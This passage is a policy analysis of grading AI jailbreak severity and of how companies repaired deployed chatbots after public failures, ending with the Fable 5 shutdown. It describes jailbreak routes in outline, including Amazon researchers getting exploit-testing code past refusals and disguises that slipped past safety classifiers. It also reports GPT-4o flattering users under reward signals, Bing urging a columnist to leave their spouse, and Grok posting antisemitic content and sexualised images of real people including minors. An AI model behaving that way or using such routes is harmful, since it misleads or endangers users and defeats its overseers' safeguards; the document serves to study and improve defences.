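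A finding with a capability gain score of 0 is graded CJS-0, whatever it scores on the other axes. For example, a technique that scores 1 for gain and 2 on every other axis has a total of 7. If a public tool catches up and the gain falls to 0, the finding becomes CJS-0 rather than dropping to a total of 6. The most important decision in the procedure can therefore be whether to score a small gain as 0 or 1.

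That technique's total of 7 is also higher than the 5 for a jailbreak that found one of the worst flaws in internet history before anyone else. Staff would have to use their judgment to correct this, and Anthropic's first reason for raising a grade covers this case. But if staff have to override the total for the scale's own main example, the total is a weak guide to how serious narrow but dangerous findings are.

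### Whether the scores should be added

Adding a score for secrecy to a score for hacking ability looks arbitrary, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Suppose the danger is roughly a product: how much an attacker gains, times how many things they can attack, times how easily they can do it, times how likely they are to have the technique. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(gain × breadth × ease × discoverability) = log gain + log breadth + log ease + log discoverability

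If each point on an axis stands for a several-fold increase, adding points is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. Anthropic's description of the scale as "logarithmic in spirit" fits this reading. The scale also needs a special rule for zero gain, because multiplying by zero gives zero however large the other factors are, and adding points can't reproduce that.

The relative weighting of the axes is harder to defend. One point of discoverability should count as much as one point of capability gain only if both multiply the danger by about the same amount. Anthropic's draft gives no evidence that they do. Data on which past jailbreaks criminals used, and how much damage followed, could help set the weights.

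If a grade counts discoverability, a technique that its finder leaks gets a higher grade than one the finder keeps confidential. That makes sense for deciding how fast to act, but if a company also tied rewards to the grade, it would pay careless finders more than discreet ones. It would be better to leave discoverability out when setting the reward.

### Grades go out of date

A grade is valid only for the date it was assigned, because capability gain depends on what other tools can do. The rule against lowering a grade limits staff discretion within one assessment, but a later assessment can start again with a new baseline, as in the Log4Shell example.

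Baselines change because rival models improve, scanners add newly published flaws, and defenders adopt methods that were once rare. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that a hacking capability considered advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. A year earlier, the Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already described how to choose a baseline as an open question.

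There is a good case for letting grades fall. If anyone can find a flaw with a free scanner, stopping Fable 5 from finding it protects nobody and hinders people trying to fix it. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its classifiers, which are supposed to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. The company considers finding the rest low-risk.

The baseline is hard to set because it may include other companies' models that have weak safeguards. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but that an attacker could break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. If one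 of these weaker models counts as an existing tool, jailbreaks on every other model of similar ability get a lower grade. It's unclear whether it should count, since an attacker has to jailbreak that model too.

A moving baseline can also hide a steady rise in danger. Suppose five companies release models in turn, each slightly better at hacking than the last. A jailbreak of any one of them gives an attacker only a little more capability than the previous model did, so each gets a low score for gain. After several releases, the models may do things that no tool could do at the start, even though no single jailbreak scored high for gain. A company can use the CJS grade to estimate roughly how much its own repair would achieve. To track the total danger, somebody would also have to compare each jailbroken model with a fixed point, such as the tools available in January 2026.

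Speed also complicates the baseline. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats an increase in the scale and speed of attacks as a risk in its own right, which it calls throughput uplift. A jailbroken model may do only what a skilled person could, but do it to a thousand companies in an afternoon. According to Mitchell, the draft counts a large saving in time, expertise or resources as a gain, so such a jailbreak shouldn't automatically score zero.

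### Who decides the grade

The developer will usually estimate the capability gain, since it has the best access to the model, but it also has an interest in a low grade. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has contacts at many of the companies whose models FAR.AI tests. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers dispute how severe FAR.AI's findings are, decide alone when to improve their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on any particular finding.

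The rule that judgment can only raise a grade gives limited protection, because the scores are also judgments. The rule stops a manager from cutting a CJS-3 to a CJS-1 after scoring, but a developer that wants a low grade can still argue that the gain was zero, which ends the scoring. An outside grader, or two graders who work separately and publish how often they agree, would give better protection.

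Outsiders can also overestimate a capability. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) gives historical examples of capabilities that security researchers studied heavily but that never became practical threats. It recommends considering how attackers operate and what damage would follow, as well as what a model can do. CJS partly covers this through ease of weaponization, but it has no axis for whether anyone is using the jailbreak.

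That is a surprising omission, since AI companies can often find out. A software maker rarely sees what happens on its customers' computers, but a company that runs its model on its own servers can search its records for a known technique. Anthropic now has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Evidence that 50 accounts used a jailbreak last week would help set priorities at least as much as an estimate of how easily attackers might discover it.

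The grade also leaves out where the model is used. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live systems by itself, where the same jailbreak is far more dangerous. A developer can't know every customer's setup, so customers would have to adjust the grade themselves, and most organizations never did this with CVSS scores.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a neutral body should own any common scale, because companies that grade flaws in their own products will have trouble being believed. It favors OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common security risks, though the newsletter's author is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US government agencies set hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Those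 levels would apply to whole models and determine the safeguards each needs, so companies would still need a way to grade individual jailbreaks.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale that rates jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely match three of the CJS axes, which is probably not a coincidence because Anthropic co-founded the Forum. A shared scale would make it harder for one company to choose flattering definitions, but the graders would still work for the companies whose models they grade.

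### Other ways to measure severity

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), at version 0.8 in mid-2026, covers a wider range of problems than CJS, including poisoned training data, manipulated models and misaligned agents, though the first version concentrates on agents. Like CVSS, it produces a number from factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. Its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US government bodies, which makes it more plausibly independent than a scale drafted by one developer. But a score that covers both poisoned data and a hijacked agent can't reflect much of what is specific to either.

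0DIN, which runs a bounty for jailbreaks, almost entirely avoids the question of uplift. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 for jailbreak techniques, based partly on automated modules that rate, from 0 to 100, how much prohibited content an answer contains. For the anthrax module, 0DIN accepts jailbreaks for its bounty if they score 70% or above.

Researchers can run these checks on answers before submitting them, so a finder and a company should get the same result. A fixed checklist also doesn't change when a rival releases a better model. But it doesn't measure whether an answer would help someone who already has a search engine, unless its designers planned for that. It also encourages people to write prompts that satisfy the checklist, much as testers exploited the scoring rules in Anthropic's closed bounty.

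FAR.AI's measure uses a single unit, dollars, so nobody has to add unlike things. A company can compare the cost of a jailbreak with what an attacker would be willing to pay. But the cost doesn't measure how much damage would follow. A $300 jailbreak that helps build a weapon is much worse than a $3 one that produces insults.

### Harm without an attacker

If a chatbot encourages a distressed user to hurt themselves without anyone having tricked it, there is no jailbreak to grade, and CJS doesn't apply. Applying the rubric anyway would give an absurd grade of CJS-0, the same as a tutorial example of SQL injection, because no attacker gained any capability.

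The alternatives do little better:

| Method | What it grades | Result | A chatbot that encourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS | A jailbreak that unlocks hacking | Five levels | Out of scope |
| AIVSS | Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | A number | A poor fit, because exploitability assumes an attacker |
| 0DIN's score | A jailbreak technique | 0 to 10 | Could measure the content only if 0DIN had a module for it |
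| FAR.AI's leaderboard | A model's safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse | An attacker's cost in dollars | Out of scope |
| Claude's self-assessment | A single conversation | A type of harm and a priority for human review | Possibly, if the model recognizes the danger |

In *JEF Framework Expansion*, Thal (2026) writes that 0DIN's modules cover harms such as illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. Thal does not list self-harm among them.

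Self-assessment comes closest because it grades conversations rather than techniques. On Fable 5, Zhang and colleagues found that it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, which would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, so staff depend on the priority score to decide what to read. But Anthropic built the system to detect misuse, so it looks for harmful requests, and a lonely person asking for comfort hasn't made one. The model that gave the bad answer also assesses it, and if it missed the user's distress the first time, it may miss it again.

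A useful grade for this kind of harm would depend on how badly a person could be hurt, whether the harm is reversible, how many people are exposed and how often the failure occurs. If a chatbot has a million conversations a week with people in distress and encourages self-harm in one of every 50,000, that is 20 conversations a week. FLARE-AI's separate ratings for individual and social harm are a start, but the person filing the report assigns them and usually can't know how many others were affected.

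Companies would still have to rank these failures against jailbreaks when both need the same engineers. There is no obvious way to compare a failure that puts 20 people a week in immediate danger with a CJS-3 technique that no criminal has used yet. A company could keep separate queues, with staff reserved for each, and move any report of a likely death or serious injury straight to the front. That would at least stop the failures with the best-developed severity scale from taking up all the staff's attention.

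## Repairing a released model: what companies did after public failures

Once staff have graded a failure, they have to change a product that people are already using. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can do this in several ways, and the quickest ones leave the model itself unchanged.

### Six repairs, roughly from fastest to slowest

A company can switch a feature off within minutes of deciding to. This stops new failures completely, but honest users lose the feature, and the fault is still there if the company turns it back on. It also doesn't remove what the model has already produced. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted sexualised images of real people on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the images of children in the researchers' sample were still accessible on 15 January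 2026. Images from deleted posts still opened at their direct web addresses.

A company can instead keep the feature and, within hours or days, limit who may use it, how much, or in which countries. A limit that cuts use by 90% cuts failures by roughly 90% too, but everyone who still has access is as likely to get a bad result as before. Honest users who lose access are no better off than if the company had switched the feature off.

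Most chatbots also have standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the company places before every conversation and users don't normally see. Staff can rewrite these in minutes, and honest users may notice little difference. But the instructions steer a model without removing what it learned in training. In July 2025, according to Maginative, Musk complained that he had spent several hours on Grok's instructions and there was still "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying system to which a company adds its instructions and filters.

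OpenAI took about 24 hours to return ChatGPT to its previous model in April 2025 because it had to keep the service stable during the switch. Rolling back a model also removes whatever the update had improved. It requires an older model without the fault, so it can't help with a new product or with a jailbreak that also works on the old version.

Adding or retraining a safety classifier usually takes days or weeks, because staff have to write rules, produce training examples and test the result. In June 2026 Anthropic took less than three weeks to train one that blocked a reported way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards in over 99% of cases, though the company acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. A classifier doesn't change the model behind it, so anyone who gets past the classifier can still use the model's dangerous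 abilities.

Classifiers also cost money to run. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%. The newer design adds about 1% to computing costs because it screens every exchange with an inexpensive check on the model's internal activity and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. It also wrongly refuses fewer harmless requests, 0.05% compared with 0.38% before.

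A classifier can make even a successful attack less useful. Some of the disguises that got past Anthropic's classifiers also lowered the model's score on a test of expert-level science, from 74% to as low as 32%. Other disguises lowered it less, so attackers may find ones that keep more of the model's ability.

Retraining is the slowest repair. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. Retraining can remove a fault at its source, and honest users may notice only the improvement. But it affects many behaviours together, so it can also introduce new faults, as when one of these updates made GPT‑4o flatter users.

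### The safety margin and who pays for it

No classifier perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so a company has to choose which mistakes it prefers. Anthropic chooses to accept more false alarms by blocking some probably harmless requests as a safety margin.

Suppose a classifier estimates how likely each request is to be dangerous, and a chatbot receives a million biology questions, 100 of them dangerous. If the classifier blocks everything it rates at 50% or higher, it might stop 90 of the dangerous questions and 500 harmless ones. If it blocks everything it rates at 5% or higher, it might stop 99 dangerous questions and 40,000 harmless ones. The lower threshold blocks nine more dangerous questions and 39,500 more harmless ones, or about 4,400 harmless questions for each additional dangerous one. That is worthwhile if one of the nine could help someone make a biological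 weapon, but not if the worst outcome is a rude joke.

The margin also makes jailbreaks harder. Someone who disguises a dangerous question might lower its rating from 90% to 20%, which gets it past the 50% threshold but not the 5% one.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with an especially wide safety margin, blocking almost all biology questions. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. A less capable Claude model answered the blocked questions, including ones about users' symptoms, lab results or biology homework. Anthropic argued that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months, which would have made users in every other field wait too.

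On 7 August, about two months after launch, Anthropic narrowed the biology blocks. Staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model.

Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm. If so, most of what the old classifier blocked was material Anthropic now considers safe to allow. The change need not have made the model riskier, because a more accurate classifier can block fewer harmless requests without missing more dangerous ones. But "generally" is much vaguer than 85%, so the benefit to users is easier to judge than the effect on safety.

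Professional biologists gained less because Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers separate access.

Users could see when this happened, but Fable 5 also launched with hidden safeguards that limited its help with developing advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic made them visible and apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff", according to Fortune (2026). The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Users who know that a classifier was triggered can rephrase the question, complain or use another product. If the safeguard is hidden, they may conclude that the model is bad at the task, and the company never hears about the false alarm.

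### Tay, Bing and Gemini

In March 2016, years before ChatGPT, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter. In less than 24 hours, users baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it down, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Microsoft later released a different chatbot in its place.

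Microsoft opened Bing chat to testers on 7 February 2023. In long conversations the chatbot insulted some users, and it urged a *New York Times* columnist to leave their spouse. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day instead of withdrawing the chatbot. This addressed the problem, which appeared mainly in long conversations, but it also cut short harmless ones.

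In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot responded to ordinary requests for pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers with some images of Black and Asian people in uniform. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where that made no sense. On 22 February, three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from making any images of people, whatever the request. It began restoring the ability six months later, at the end of August, with a newer image model, starting with paying users.

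### GPT‑4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI documented its repair of GPT‑4o unusually well. It began rolling out an update to the model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Over the weekend staff watched usage and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they began returning to the older model.

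The fault came from training. After a model has learned from example answers, OpenAI has it write responses, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards responses that score well. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

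For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the users' signal gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for 60%, the flattering one does, by 7.2 to 6.8, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's trial before launch had a similar weakness. It compared the new model with the old one partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which answers users preferred. Training had rewarded the model for that kind of approval, so its success in the trial was weak evidence that the update was good.

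The other evidence came from experienced staff who chat with each new model before launch, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some worried about the change in tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT‑4o for a while. OpenAI now says launching despite their doubts was "the wrong call". It's hard to tell how clear the warning was without knowing how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine.

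OpenAI's first public explanation was short and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison criticized it as "relatively thin". When OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May, he welcomed it and compared it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

Outsiders were also investigating. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, then compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback. Comparing prompts could reveal bad instructions, but not a change in the reward signals, which only OpenAI could see.

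OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, let volunteers try some models early, announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. This commitment matters most for new kinds of failure, which a test for sycophancy would miss.

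### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that affected how Grok's account on X replied to posts. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes unprovoked. xAI disabled the account's replies after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

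xAI's explanation changed over the following days. In its first statement, the company thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify problems quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which put part of the blame on people who manipulated it. Late on 11 July xAI apologized and blamed its own update, which had brought back outdated instructions.

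xAI staff had found the harmful lines in Grok's instructions through experiments, including ablations, in which they removed parts of the instructions to see what changed. One was an instruction to be blunt and not to fear offending politically correct people. Others were instructions to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, reply like a human and keep things engaging. When Grok replied to hateful posts, these instructions led it to produce more hate. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

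Musk's complaint about the foundation model on 12 July suggests that the old instructions were not the only cause. If Grok had also absorbed extremist material in training, removing those instructions was not a complete repair, because different ones could bring the material out again. Outsiders could investigate this by giving the published instructions to other companies' models and checking whether they produced anything worse than rudeness.

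xAI had published Grok's system prompt before. In May 2025 Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and the company blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. Publishing it let outsiders look for bad instructions. It didn't prevent the July failure, when an update elsewhere in the code added instructions that xAI no longer meant to use.

### Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025

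The next failure at xAI was just as public, but the company took much longer to act. According to Newswav, X gave users a feature for altering real photos on 29 December 2025. People asked Grok to undress the women and children in them, and it posted the results publicly. The press had reported similar requests as early as May.

Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

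Estimates of how many were sexualised depend on the definition. Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, also counted men and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. From a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January, it estimated that 65%, or about three million, were sexualised.

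The center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies more than 23,000 in total. Allowing for random variation in the sample, the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the low end is more than 1,700 a day.

X first responded officially on 3 January, after nearly a week of complaints. It blamed users for their prompts and threatened to suspend them, but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 8 January (Newswav gives the 9th), X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users. This sharply reduced the number of images, but paying users could still make them.

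On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirmed that the block covered all users, including subscribers. X also restricted some image generation based on users' location, according to DW.

These repairs worked on only part of the product. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of the Grok images sampled on X around the new year showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. By 13 and 14 January, the share was less than 10%. X announced its editing block on the 14th, so earlier measures, some perhaps unannounced, probably caused much of the drop. Grok then mostly ignored requests on X to show people in bikinis, but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece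 swimsuits.

Futurism reported that Grok's own website and app continued to produce photorealistic nude images of real people. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images made with Grok that appeared to show minors, and it reported them to French regulators.

Governments reacted faster than X did. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. On 6 January Britain's top technology official demanded urgent action, and Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission had denounced Grok. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January, though both restored it within weeks. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two days before X announced its broader block. The timing suggests that official pressure contributed to X's decision, though X was also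 facing furious users.

Regulators have been much slower to reach conclusions. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that Grok had broken privacy law, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open when Ofcom updated it on 14 October, nine months after it began. Ofcom had found that some accounts without verified ages could see pornography on X, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed the problem immediately, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

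British law covers X better than it covers Grok. Ofcom says the current rules limit what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The standalone chatbot was also the part of the product with the weaker repair. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images even when users said that the people in them had not consented.

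The EU's investigation was also unresolved in early December 2026, the week the EU's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. The Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material on X as "low risk". Vergnolle questions whether a new rule will achieve more than enforcing the existing ones. That doubt seems justified, because X already had a duty to look for this danger before it released the feature.

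### Whether a bounty would have caught these failures

Only Tay's failure came close to a jailbreak. In the other five cases, people mostly used the product as its maker had built it. Many of those who asked Grok to undress strangers in images meant harm, but they didn't need a jailbreak. A company that sorts reports into jailbreaks by malicious users and accidents that happen to innocent ones has no obvious category for these requests.

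The failures also became public mainly through social media and the press rather than through a reporting form. Grok's bad answers were public posts on X that anyone could share. OpenAI also had its own usage data and feedback, which it could check without waiting for a report.

A bounty would probably have been too slow for two of the failures. Grok's outdated instructions were live for only 16 hours. OpenAI's update lasted a few days, and because the company hadn't announced it, testers had no particular reason to look for a change. Even a prompt report of flattery would have resembled the impressions that OpenAI had already set aside. Testing before release would avoid the delay, but Grok's testers would have needed the exact instructions as well as the model.

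A tester could have demonstrated the problem with Grok's images in an afternoon, using a photo of a consenting adult. But news reports had described it seven months before the surge, so the company's unwillingness to act was a bigger problem than any lack of information. A bounty couldn't have covered the images of children, because a tester who tried to produce them might be committing a crime.

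A broad contest might have been better at finding the failures in Bing and Gemini. A tester who chatted with Bing for two hours, or asked Gemini for historical scenes from a dozen countries, had a good chance of running into them. A bounty that pays only for weapons jailbreaks would have given testers no reason to try either.

How fast companies acted seems to have depended more on their own view of the behaviour than on public attention. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery, and xAI called Grok's antisemitic posts horrific and stopped them within a day. X first treated Grok's images as misconduct by its users and took ten days to restrict them, even though a limit to paying users required no new research.

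These cases are a biased sample because they include only failures that were publicized. Suppose AI products have 100 serious failures, half of them jailbreaks. If the public hears about 2% of the jailbreaks, which people have reasons to keep secret, and 20% of the other failures, it will know of one jailbreak and ten other failures. Jailbreaks would then look rare even though they made up half of the failures. Some jailbreaks do become known, such as the one Amazon researchers reported, which started Fable 5's trouble in June 2026. The sample also leaves out faults that companies repaired quietly and harm in private chats that nobody recognized.

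The table counts hours from the release of each product, feature or update, because it's often unclear when a company first learned of a problem. The times for Bing and Gemini would be much shorter if counted from the first wave of complaints, and the time for Grok's images would rise to about eight months if counted from the first news reports. Most of the figures are approximate, since companies usually gave dates without times.

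| Failure | First repair | Hours from release | Later repair | Hours from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Shutdown | Under 24 | None | – |
| Bing chat, February 2023 | Cap on conversation length | About 240 | Gradual changes to the cap | – |
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Pause on all images of people | About 500 | Gradual return with a newer image model | About 5,000 |
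| GPT‑4o's flattery, April 2025 | New system prompt | About 80 | Return to the older model | About 120 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Pause on replies | 16 | Removal of the old instructions | Within about 96 |
| Grok's sexualised images, December 2025 | Limit to paying users on X | About 240 to 265 | Block on such edits by Grok's account on X | About 385 |

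## The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June 2026, less than four days after its public release. Outsiders had tested the model and reported a failure, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The US government then used export law to settle the dispute within a day.

### The launch and the first claims

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted organizations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to everyone, so its case for releasing Fable 5 depended on the safeguards.

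According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty also found none in over 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success are still compatible with a rate of one universal jailbreak about every 330 hours.

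*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing Fable 5's model card, that the AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic evidently didn't count this jailbreak as universal. In April, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 in six hours.

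Within two days of the launch, the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. This is plausible because the product passes sensitive questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said the other answers contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals, but the separate safety classifiers had kept working.

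The distinction between refusals and classifiers is fair. But Anthropic also said that a true jailbreak must give meaningful help with a high-risk activity, which makes severity part of the definition. A company using this definition can respond to a report of a minor jailbreak by saying that no jailbreak occurred.

The bounty company 0DIN tried its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on the new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 worked on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The shutdown cut the testing short, so the true number is probably higher. Hall doesn't say how many of the 11 involved hacking. Hall blames Pliny for the shutdown, but both Anthropic and the government's defenders trace it to a different report by Amazon researchers.

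### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner. Most public information about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a company that advises on handling vulnerability reports. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion.

Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known bugs and new code in which they had planted bugs. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but wrote patches when asked to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the patches, in several manual steps.

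Anthropic's account of 30 June sounds more serious. The company said the technique got the model to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Its first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only the vulnerabilities. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Amazon's concerns centred on this kind of demonstration code, according to people familiar with them.

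Both accounts may describe the same code. One way to test a patch is to attempt the attack, which should succeed on the old version of the program and fail on the new one. A defender needs a script that does this to know that the repair worked, but an attacker can run the same script against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

Moussouris concludes that Amazon had found the model doing ordinary defensive work. Defenders need AI that can find bugs, fix them and check the fix, and she argues that no developer can remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi also denies that what Amazon found was a jailbreak. He adds that an attacker who still has to work out the weakness and assemble the exploit gains little over using a weaker model.

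The patches in the finding were within Anthropic's published rules for its classifiers, but the one piece of exploit code arguably wasn't. Anthropic lists fixing simple or already known vulnerabilities as a benign use that it doesn't intend to block. It lists developing exploits as a high-risk use that it does intend to block, with no exception for exploits that other models can write.

Anthropic's main defence was that the finding gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, three other models (Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

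Moussouris appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report. She said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026), and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose her, so she wasn't a neutral reviewer. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order without reading the report. The letter shows that her view of defensive work is widely shared in the profession, but it isn't evidence about what Amazon found.

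### How the report reached the government

| Date (2026, US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By 11 June | Pliny claims a jailbreak, which Anthropic disputes |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials about his researchers' finding |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
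| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models go offline for everyone |
| 13 June | David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publishes an account of the dispute |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington end without a deal |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
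| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Fortune (2026) could not establish when Amazon did so or why it was testing Fable 5.

Accounts differ on how deliberately Amazon involved the government. Two people familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials that had been scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. People close to Amazon have a reason to prefer the first account, since the company had invested at least $13 billion in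 Anthropic.

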